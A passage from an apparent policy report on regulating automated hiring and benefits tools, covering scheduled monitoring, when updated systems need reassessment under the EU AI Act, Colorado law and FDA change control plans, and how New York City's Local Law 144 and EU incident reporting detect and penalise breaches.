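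The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires federal departments to have processes for monitoring a system's outcomes "on a scheduled basis". This monitoring is meant to guard against unintentional outcomes and to verify compliance with the directive and with the legislation governing the department and its program. The monitoring clause lets each department choose its measures, thresholds and intervals, so a department that checks a single average once a year could claim to comply.

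The legal check is the clause's best feature, because a ratio can stay steady while a system applies an unlawful rule to everyone, as Robodebt did with its formula. Under a duty like Canada's, the Australian department would have had to check regularly whether its debts complied with social security law, and it would have found the tribunal's decisions against averaging hard to leave out. It might still have reached the answer it wanted, since it would have been checking itself.

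### Who should do the monitoring

Cost is the usual objection to a monitoring duty, and it has some force. Rao and colleagues describe workshops with people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants said that customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring, that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, and that qualified staff are hard to find. Their comments, mostly about generative AI, show what practitioners find difficult, but they don't measure how often monitoring fails or what it costs.

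The statistics are a stronger objection for small organisations. An employer that receives 20 applications a month from group B would need almost nine years to collect 2,130. A law that made this employer test for moderate changes in selection rates would produce paperwork and false alarms. Only the developer, which can combine counts from many customers, can detect a modest fault in the model. The small employer can still take steps that don't need a large sample, such as having someone read a few rejected applications each month, recording every change to the cut-off, and reporting errors to the developer. Those checks would have found both the misread job date and the faulty form.

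## Deciding when a changed system must be assessed again

Drift is unplanned, so an organisation can find it only by monitoring. When an organisation changes a system deliberately, it can test the new version before it affects anyone, and a law can require it to. It is hard to decide which changes should require a new assessment. A hiring tool's developer may release an update every few weeks, and few developers could repeat a full assessment each time.

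### Who makes a change and who knows of it

Suppose a retail chain rents a hiring tool whose developer built it on another company's general-purpose language model. After release, at least six kinds of deliberate change can alter who gets an interview:

| Change | Who makes it | Who else finds out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer applications | The developer | The employer, if the developer tells it |
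| A new cut-off or new scoring weights | The employer, in the tool's settings | The developer, only if it can see customers' settings |
| A new data source, such as attendance records | Either company | The other, if the two have to connect their systems |
| A new use, such as choosing staff for promotion | The employer | The developer, perhaps never |
| Continuous learning from recruiters' choices | The software, in a way the developer designed | Both companies, only if they compare results over time |
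| A new version of the language model inside the tool | The model's supplier | The developer, from the supplier's notice; the employer, if the developer passes it on |

Applicants are unlikely to hear of any of these changes.

The supplier's update is the hardest change to control. A developer can often choose a fixed, dated version of a language model and test the next one on stored applications before switching. This works until the supplier retires the old version, when the developer must switch by the supplier's deadline even if it hasn't finished testing. If the developer always uses the latest version, the tool can change overnight, and the developer may first learn of it from a customer's complaint. A new version that is better at most tasks may still treat seasonal work or foreign qualifications differently from the old one.

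The EU's AI Act does little to make companies tell each other about changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, finds that the Act contains little on how they should do so. A company that modifies someone else's system does not appear to have a direct duty to inform the original developer. An employer that wants notice of a new model should therefore require it in the contract.

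### What each law counts as a material change

Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does either of two things:

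- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight;
- it modifies the intended purpose for which the developer assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), changes to the performance or other aspects of a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

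CERRE applies this test to a retailer's tool that the developer assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. CERRE finds the answer less clear if the developer swaps the language model, or if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the cut-off. The answer depends largely on what the initial assessment covered. In June 2026, the European Commission was preparing guidelines on the question.

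A developer can therefore reduce its later duties by describing future changes broadly at the start. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. For hiring tools, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself. If it wrote that it "may retrain the model and replace its components", no outside body would have to approve that wording before release, though a regulator could dispute it later.

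Colorado's new law defines two kinds of change to a system. A "material update" is a new version, patch or other revision that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use, or to affect the stated use itself. This includes changes to model parameters and default settings, but excludes routine maintenance, cosmetic changes and bug fixes unless they materially influence the outputs, performance or stated use. Retraining that shifts many applicants' scores is therefore a material update. An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is for, judged by its intended purpose, documentation, advertising, configuration or contracts. Turning a tool for scheduling interviews into one for ranking candidates is an example.

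In both cases, the Colorado General Assembly requires the developer to inform each deployer within a reasonable time. The same duty applies when the system's limitations or risk mitigation change. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The law does not require the deployer to test the new version or reassess its effects. The repealed law gave deployers 90 days to complete a new impact assessment after an "intentional and substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination.

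Canada's directive requires federal departments to review and update the impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. New York City requires a new bias audit every year, whether or not the system has changed.

| Change | EU AI Act | Colorado | Canada, if a federal department uses the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Notice to deployers if it is likely to materially affect outputs | Depends on whether retraining changes the "functionality" |
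| Developer replaces the language model | The same test | The same test | Probably an updated assessment |
| Deployer lowers the cut-off | Unclear | No notice | Probably nothing before the scheduled review |
| Deployer starts using the tool for promotions | Probably a new assessment | No notice, since the duty falls on developers | Updated assessment, because the scope has changed |

Colorado's test for updates is the clearest of these because it depends on whether the results change, which is what applicants would notice. But it covers only changes made by the developer. A developer that lowers the default cut-off may have to notify every employer, while an employer that makes the same change in its own settings does not have to tell anyone, even though the effect on its applicants is identical.

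### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. It has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer usually has to make a new submission to change a device significantly. A 2022 law lets it instead include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new submission.

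FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts in detail. The last column shows how the same plan might look for a hiring tool.

| Part | What the FDA recommends | What a hiring tool's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether all sites get the same version | Retrain every three months on the last year's applications, with the same data fields, for all customers |
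| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test each version against pass marks set in advance, and inform users | Run each new version on 2,000 stored applications from each group; do not release it if any group's selection rate is 2 points or more below the original version's; tell employers 30 days ahead |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Last year's hires may reflect recruiters' preferences, so check the training data for groups that employers rarely hired |

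Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data, and should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

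Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Of the plans that described how users would be notified, only 30% included writing to them directly. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so manufacturers lacked it for most of the period studied. A plan also helps only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying for authorisation. *The proposed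 reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says this is often impossible for innovative devices.

There is little public evidence on how updates made under a plan turn out. Some comes from Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Its first version used only the scan, and the second also considers age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version found 34 of the 83 and the second found 37, a difference that could be due to chance.

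The plan tested whether the new version might be more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The new version passed easily, because the data made it unlikely that detection of the disease had fallen by more than about one point. But the margin is generous, since a loss of 10 points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test does not show how either version performs on today's patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. This was also the first update, so the version it replaced was the original, and the case cannot show whether a plan prevents gradual decline over many updates.

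### Whether such plans suit hiring and benefits

The most useful feature for a hiring tool is the pass mark set in advance. Like a monitoring threshold, it makes a bad result harder to explain away. Comparing versions on stored applications also takes little work once the developer has the data.

Other features are harder to transfer to hiring. In the Fibresolve study, doctors had examined surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients, so the researchers had good evidence of who was ill. An employer has no comparable evidence about the applicants it rejected. A medical plan also binds only the manufacturer, whereas in hiring the employer controls the cut-off and how the system is used. A hiring plan would therefore need a second part, in which each employer lists the settings it may change and the tests it will run before changing them.

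Manufacturers also have a reason to write a plan for the FDA, because they then do not have to make a new submission. Employers and developers of hiring tools in the United States do not need a regulator's permission, so a plan would bring them no comparable benefit. A plan does bring a benefit in Europe, where a planned change does not trigger a new conformity assessment, but no official reviews the plan for a hiring tool first. Random checks by a regulator, like those suggested for bias audits, would discourage vague plans.

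The model may suit benefits systems better, because many of their changes are predictable and the right answers are known. An agency could plan to update its income limits every April and test the result on 500 claims that caseworkers had calculated by hand. A new method of calculation, such as Robodebt's averaging, should be outside the plan and go to the agency's lawyers.

Even a well-run plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms on the ward. The developer recalibrates the risk program as planned, and its accuracy improves. But the ratings now mean something different, so the ward program may give worse warnings even though it hasn't changed. The same could happen if a résumé-reading program began passing different dates to a ranking tool. The plan should therefore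 list the systems that use the output, and the test should include them.

### Five small steps

Comparing each update only with the one before can hide a slow decline, just as month-to-month comparisons can in monitoring. Suppose a developer must reassess its hiring tool whenever an update lowers a group's selection rate by 2 percentage points or more. Group A's rate stays at 40%. Group B's starts at 34%, and each of five updates lowers it by 1.5 points:

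| Version | Group B's selection rate | Impact ratio | Fall since previous version | Fall since original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 0.85 | | |
| Update 1 | 32.5% | 0.81 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 2 | 31.0% | 0.78 | 1.5 points | **3.0 points** |
| Update 3 | 29.5% | 0.74 | 1.5 points | **4.5 points** |
| Update 4 | 28.0% | 0.70 | 1.5 points | **6.0 points** |
| Update 5 | 26.5% | 0.66 | 1.5 points | **7.5 points** |

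No update reaches the 2-point threshold, so the developer never reassesses the tool. If 200 members of group B apply each month, the fifth version selects 15 fewer of them than the original did. If the developer had compared each update with the original, the second would have triggered a reassessment.

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen without anyone exploiting the threshold, because tests sometimes approve a harmful update by chance. If a test wrongly approves one harmful update in 20, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates gets through is 64%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval policies. Two policies that limited the error rate over the whole series of updates controlled bio-creep and still approved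 most useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such guarantees hold only if the kinds of cases stay the same over time, which is unlikely in hiring.

Deliberate changes are easier to compare with the original system than drift is, because the developer can run both versions on the same applications. Suppose the original selects 680 of 2,000 stored applications from group B. The first update drops 50 of those and adds 20 others, so it selects 650, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. If each changed decision were equally likely to help or harm the applicant, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Detecting the same fall in live results would take about 15,500 decisions before the update and as many after it, by the formula in the previous section. At 200 decisions a month, each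 period would last more than six years.

The comparison requires the developer to keep the original version working, which may be impossible once a supplier retires the language model inside it. The developer can instead save the original's decisions on a fixed set of applications, but that set will become outdated as the labour market changes. Developers may also learn to tune their systems to a test set they use repeatedly. Adding recent applications each year helps with both problems, as long as the original can still score them.

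A fixed baseline also produces more reassessments. In the example, every version from the second update onwards is more than 2 points below the original, so each would need reassessment. If the developer adopted a new baseline after each reassessment, only two would be needed, after updates 2 and 4. But if the assessors approved the tool both times, the baseline would fall to 28% and the ratio to 0.70. As with monitoring, the law or the plan therefore needs an absolute limit as well. A minimum ratio of 0.80 would stop the decline at the second update.

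### Events or the calendar

A fixed schedule like New York's yearly audit can miss changes made between audits. Suppose an auditor tests the retail chain's tool in early January and the developer replaces its language model on 1 February. The chain can rely on the old audit for another eleven months, in which about 8,800 people will apply. An applicant could argue that the tool is no longer the one the auditor tested, but the city has no rule on when an update creates a new tool. The chain also pays the same for a yearly audit when nothing has changed.

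A duty triggered by events avoids that delay, but someone has to notice the change and admit that it is material, and the person who decides would usually have to do the extra work. A fixed date does not depend on that judgement, and a yearly check can also catch drift, changes to the cut-off and updates that nobody reported. Canada combines the two approaches, as did Colorado's repealed law, which required an assessment every year and after a substantial modification. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check for the EU, to see whether several small updates add up to a substantial modification, but adds that regulators should weigh the burden.

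Its main concern is that a strict test would discourage companies from improving their systems. The companies that support CERRE's work have an interest in that argument, but some evidence from medicine backs it. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, manufacturers often choose models that never change, to avoid the cost and paperwork of reassessment. *AEGIS* likewise describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. Neither measures how many useful updates patients have missed as a result. The effect should be weaker for hiring tools, whose developers do their own assessments and do not have to wait for an outside body.

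Repairs should be treated differently from other changes. Suppose the developer finds that its tool lists some current jobs as having ended in 2021, the error that kept the applicant in the earlier example from getting an interview. Correcting it will change many rankings. In Colorado the correction is a material update, because the exclusion for bug fixes does not cover fixes that materially influence the outputs, but the developer only has to send a notice. In the EU, "affects compliance", read literally, could include a change that improves compliance. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE recommends as a model, the test is whether the change creates a different hazard or increases the risk, and the manufacturer can skip tests of anything the change does not affect. On that approach, a repair that only removed errors would not need a new assessment.

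The deterrent could shrink further if developers were allowed to release a repair as soon as it passes a quick comparison with the original version, and to complete any fuller assessment within a fixed period, such as the 90 days in Colorado's old law. Until the repair is released, the tool goes on rejecting people because of a known error. A new use should wait until the assessment is finished, because the employer can keep using its existing procedure for promotions in the meantime.

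## How breaches come to light

If a developer decides that an update is immaterial, it will not report the change, and the applicants affected are unlikely to notice. Most of the duties described so far have the same weakness, because the organisation that owes the duty also holds the evidence of a breach. Regulators mostly get that evidence in five ways.

| Route | What it depends on | What it misses |
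|---|---|---|
| Complaints | An affected person who knows about the tool and suspects a fault | Undisclosed tools; gaps between groups |
| Inspections | Staff, expertise and a list of organisations to check | Organisations not on the list; events nobody recorded |
| Published documents | Organisations that accept that the law covers them | Organisations that publish nothing; errors in the data behind the document |
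| Incident reports | A company that notices a fault and accepts that it is serious | Faults the company never looked for |
| Journalists and researchers | Public traces, leaks or test applications | Internal records; failures too small or dull to attract attention |

Complaints work best for errors in a single case. If the tool misread the applicant's job dates, she can complain once the employer explains her rejection. But she sees only her own result, so she cannot tell that the tool selects 34% of her group and 40% of another. Someone also has to collect the complaints to find a pattern, and outsiders could not do this for Robodebt because the tribunal's decisions were unpublished.

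Published lists show a pattern only among those who report. According to City & State, when the state comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a city spokesman replied that the latest list contained a record number. That number does not show how many tools are still missing from the list.

### A search of 391 employers

New York City's hiring law relies heavily on published documents, and *Null Compliance* tested what an outsider can learn from them. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students looked for the bias audits and notices of 391 employers. They searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes in total. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

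Students found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The documents were also hard to find. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success.

Even the 5% rate for audits may be too high. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, which combined employers of recent Cornell graduates, large providers of internships and employers from a pilot study. The pilot had found 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were on the list, the draw would have included about 11 of them on average, leaving about seven audits among the other 380 employers. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and practice may differ in shops and warehouses.

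A missing audit does not prove a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its use of one, or may not know about the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is hiding or has posted where few people look. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". The researchers could count employers that had complied, but not those that had broken the law, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

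The magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed employers about the law, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits. One said it used automated decision tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That employer had changed its practice because of the law, but an outsider could not have distinguished it from one that was ignoring the law.

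Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to hide poor results, which could help a rejected applicant sue. They have little reason to fear the regulator, which cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is hiding one or didn't need one.

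### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, could have asked employers the questions that the students could not. *Null Compliance* describes the department as unable to investigate without a complaint. But the state comptroller's auditors found that the law allows it to look for breaches on its own initiative and that it rarely does, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from the employment consultancy DCI.

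The comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two-year period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Calls that failed to get through explain little of this. If both complaints came by phone and a quarter of calls got through, about eight people tried to complain, in a city with millions of workers. More likely, applicants do not know when a tool has scored them. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the department invites people to report a missing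 audit, summary or notice. But people who receive no notice usually have no reason to suspect that a tool was used, so they are unlikely to report the breach.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who carried them out, the data and methods, and public posting. No one has ruled on whether these were violations, and several could concern the same company, but the difference is still large. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, as its procedures provided.

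The review drew all 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. It therefore could not have found an employer that had published nothing, so only employers that posted an audit risked scrutiny.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources obliged it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt say it promised, among other things, to track complaints from start to finish, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. The department declined to study why complaints were so few, to create a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might review some.

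The rejected steps were the most likely to show whether breaches were widespread. The department had received two complaints in two years, and its review covered only employers that had published audits, so it had little evidence either way.

In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She promised to continue an "education-first approach". The lack of expertise and resources is a reasonable excuse for a slow start, but it doesn't explain why the department left the technology office's expertise largely unused.

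### What the city has done in 2026

The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. Levine told the council on 29 May that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed the year's cases, which included settlements over delivery workers' pay, fast-food workers' schedules and fees charged to restaurants. None of the cases he listed was brought under the hiring-tool law. There is no sign of such a case since, although an investigation can remain private for months.

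The department can act without waiting for complaints. In February it inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026). Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, so the department could send a similar letter to ask each one whether it scores candidates with software and, if so, where it has posted the audit.

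Law firms have predicted much more enforcement. In January DLA Piper wrote that employers may expect "a new phase of stringent enforcement". In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) again predicted more aggressive enforcement and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Its reasons include the new commissioner's record at the Federal Trade Commission and a new research and analytics division. These are good reasons to expect change, but firms that sell compliance advice also benefit from warning about enforcement.

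The city's stated plans point the same way. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A council bill, described by Hoodline in May, would create an office to run an online portal for complaints about unlawful AI use, conduct public outreach and recommend enforcement. The portal would help people whose calls don't reach the right office, but not those who never learn that a tool scored them.

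### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act adds a route that New York lacks. Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
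- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third category matters most for hiring, credit and benefits, because it can include unlawful discrimination. A single misread job date would probably not fall into it, but a tool that unlawfully rejected members of one ethnic group could.

The developer must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the developer, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

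| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it began. A discriminatory hiring tool used in several countries could therefore fall under the two-day limit. The developer may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline.

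After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. If the developer of the hiring tool found a serious fault, it would have to report the fault before releasing the repair. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

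These deadlines are short, but they do not begin until somebody notices the problem. The retail chain in the monitoring example needed more than ten months of decisions to detect a fall in one group's selection rate from 34% to 30%. If it never compared the groups, the 15-day deadline would never start. A company may also argue that a gap it has found is not unlawful discrimination and so not a serious incident. Authorities most need to hear about companies that do not monitor, but the duty gives them little information about those companies.

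Article 73 is in the same chapter as the monitoring duty in Article 72, so its starting date can be disputed on the same grounds. In practice, the developer of a stand-alone hiring tool has no clear duty to report before 2 December 2027, and the exemption for older systems also applies. The GDPR's duty to report data breaches within 72 hours is already in force, but it covers lost, leaked or wrongly altered personal data, not unfair decisions.

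### What public incidents can prove

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether organisations carry out these duties. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They kept 480 incidents from 2020–2026 after removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases. They then used automated text analysis to search the reports for evidence of compliance, such as words about monitoring or recalls.

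In 77.1% of the incidents they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Of the incidents to which they applied Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. The contrast between incidents that organisations detected themselves and those that outsiders detected was striking:

| Who detected the fault | Incidents | At least partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
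| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% (21 incidents) |
| Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts | 456 | 5.3% (about 24 incidents) |

The 77.1% figure does not measure how many organisations failed to monitor. A news story about a faulty system rarely describes the developer's monitoring plan, and Article 73 does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive. A developer that complied fully could therefore look the same in this database as one that did nothing. Mumtaz and colleagues treat a similar lack of information more cautiously under the GDPR, classifying 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence.

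The figure also cannot show that anyone broke the AI Act. The monitoring duty applied to nobody for almost all of the period and still has little practical effect. In addition, the percentage is based on all 480 incidents, although the duty covers only high-risk systems on the EU market.

The comparison between internal and external detection has a different flaw. Mumtaz and colleagues used the method of detection as part of the Article 72 score, so an organisation scored higher if it found its own fault. Part of the gap therefore comes from the scoring itself. They also acknowledge that organisations that monitor may be better run in other ways, and that the database misses faults that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. The table above omits those faults, however many there are.

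Outsiders detected 95% of the incidents in the study. A public database will always over-represent such cases, but a regulator that waited for companies to report would have started with very few of them. Exposure also seems to have some effect, since the system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after harm had occurred.

### Ways to find more breaches

**Declarations of exemption.** New York's easiest improvement would be to require every employer above a certain size to sign one of three statements: that it uses no software to score or rank applicants, that it uses such software but considers itself exempt, or that it uses a covered tool and has posted an audit. Failing to sign would then be a breach in itself, and a false statement would be much easier to prove than a mistaken private judgement about the law.

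In the Cornell study, some employers had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law. The form should therefore ask for facts, such as the name of the tool, whether it produces a score or ranking, and whether the employer rejects anyone whose file nobody has opened. This would add paperwork for employers that use no such tool, but they could finish it in a minute.

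*Null Compliance* proposes the more thorough solution of covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. It also recommends that employers file audits in a common format in one public place. The wider scope would remove most of the doubt about who is covered, but it would also bring in employers that barely use the score. Declarations would be easier to add to a law if legislators do not want to change its scope.

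Declarations need checking, and inspecting a random sample of employers would also show how common breaches are. If the city inspected 100 employers chosen at random and found 40 using a covered tool without an audit, the true share would probably be between 30% and 50%, which would settle the argument about whether non-compliance is widespread. If each inspection took two working days, one employee could complete all 100 in about a year.

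Random inspection is a weaker deterrent. If the law covered 10,000 employers and the city inspected 100 a year at random, each would have a 1% chance of a visit in a given year. The city should therefore use most of its inspections to follow up leads, such as discrimination lawsuits or vendors' customer lists, and choose the rest at random to find breaches that the leads miss.

An inspector cannot learn from written policies what recruiters actually did, so a regulator needs the power to demand logs and other records, staff who can analyse them, and a rule that companies keep them long enough. WilmerHale notes that New York's commissioner has subpoena authority, so the regulator there may lack expertise more than legal power. Data demands are expensive for both sides and make most sense when a declaration looks doubtful or a complaint is specific.

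Insiders can reveal what managers knew, which logs rarely show. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the decisive evidence was legal advice and drafts that many officials had seen. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, so employers may not retaliate against them. This protection will be of limited use to staff who work with hiring tools until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Insiders can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a tip justifies asking for records but doesn't prove a breach.

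In New York, the best-informed insiders are the auditors, some of whom know which clients have hidden their results. Auditors who speak up may lose business, even if the law protects them from being sued. The city could spare them the choice of whether to speak up by requiring every auditor to notify it of each completed audit, with the client's name and the date. It could then compare the notifications with the audits employers had posted.

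**Access for researchers.** The Cornell students worked for course credit, and their results helped both the department and the comptroller choose companies to examine. But researchers can detect less without access to internal records. They would need to send one employer about 1,000 fictional applications from each group to detect the difference between selection rates of 40% and 34%, by the formula in the monitoring section. Matched pairs of résumés would reduce the number, but the employer would still probably notice, and its recruiters would waste time on fictional applicants.

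A right to obtain real data would avoid this. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers get data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for hiring or credit systems. Applicants' records are sensitive, so researchers might work on a regulator's computers and take away only totals. They could then look for patterns across many employers that a rejected applicant, or an inspector visiting one company at a time, is unlikely to find.

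## Penalties, cure periods and lawsuits

A regulator that finds a breach may fine the company or order it to change the system. It may first give the company a cure period, which is time to correct the breach before the regulator can act. Rejected applicants can sometimes sue. The five main regimes differ on all of these points.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Who can act | Cure period |
|---|---|---|---|
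| New York City's hiring law | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for each later one; each day of using an unaudited tool counts separately | The city; applicants keep any existing right to sue | None |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | $20,000 per violation | The attorney general only | 60 days, until 2030, with exceptions |
| California's privacy rules | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional, before an inflation adjustment due in January 2027 | The privacy agency or the attorney general; individuals can sue only over certain data breaches | None by right |
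| GDPR, rights over automated decisions | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Data protection authorities; individuals can sue for compensation | None by right |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) | Market surveillance authorities; individuals can complain, but the Act gives them no claim for damages | None by right; an authority can set a deadline for correction and still impose a fine |

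The maximum penalty can depend more on how violations are counted than on the amount set for each one. Suppose the employer in the hiring example never sent the account that Colorado requires to the 180 applicants whose applications went unread. Each consumer counts as a separate violation under the state's consumer protection law, so the maximum would be 180 × $20,000, or $3.6 million. If the same employer ignored 180 requests for an explanation in California and the agency counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be about $479,000, or $1.4 million if the breach was intentional.

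The European limits rise with the size of the company and vary by duty. For example, the limit for failing to carry out a data protection impact assessment is half the GDPR maximum shown above.

A high maximum penalty has little effect without staff to pursue cases. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, enough for two-fifths of a lawyer's post for one year. Armstrong and Vivek (2026) explain in *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, the legislature's cost estimate, that this money was for writing the rules. They expected the department's existing staff to handle complaints under the law alongside other complaints about deceptive trade practices. They also assumed that companies would obey the law and that few court cases would follow.

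### When a breach costs less than compliance

Suppose a bias audit and the related notices cost a New York employer $20,000 a year. If the employer uses an unaudited tool on 250 working days and the city fines it $1,500 for each, a year's breach costs $375,000. (The limit for a first violation is $500, which hardly changes the total.) An employer moved by money alone will comply only if the expected fine is larger than the cost of complying:

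p × $375,000 > $20,000, so p > 5.3%

Here p is the employer's estimate of the chance that the city will catch it and impose the full fine. If the employer expected only random inspections of 1% of employers a year, the expected fine would be $3,750, and skipping the audit would save it money. At that inspection rate, the fine would have to exceed $2 million for the audit to be the less expensive choice.

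New York has no cure period. If it adopted one that waived the penalty for companies that corrected a breach within 60 days, an employer caught at the end of the year could buy an audit then and keep the $20,000 it had saved. From then on it would pay the same as its law-abiding competitors. Waiting for the city's letter would therefore be cheaper than complying, however likely the employer was to be caught.

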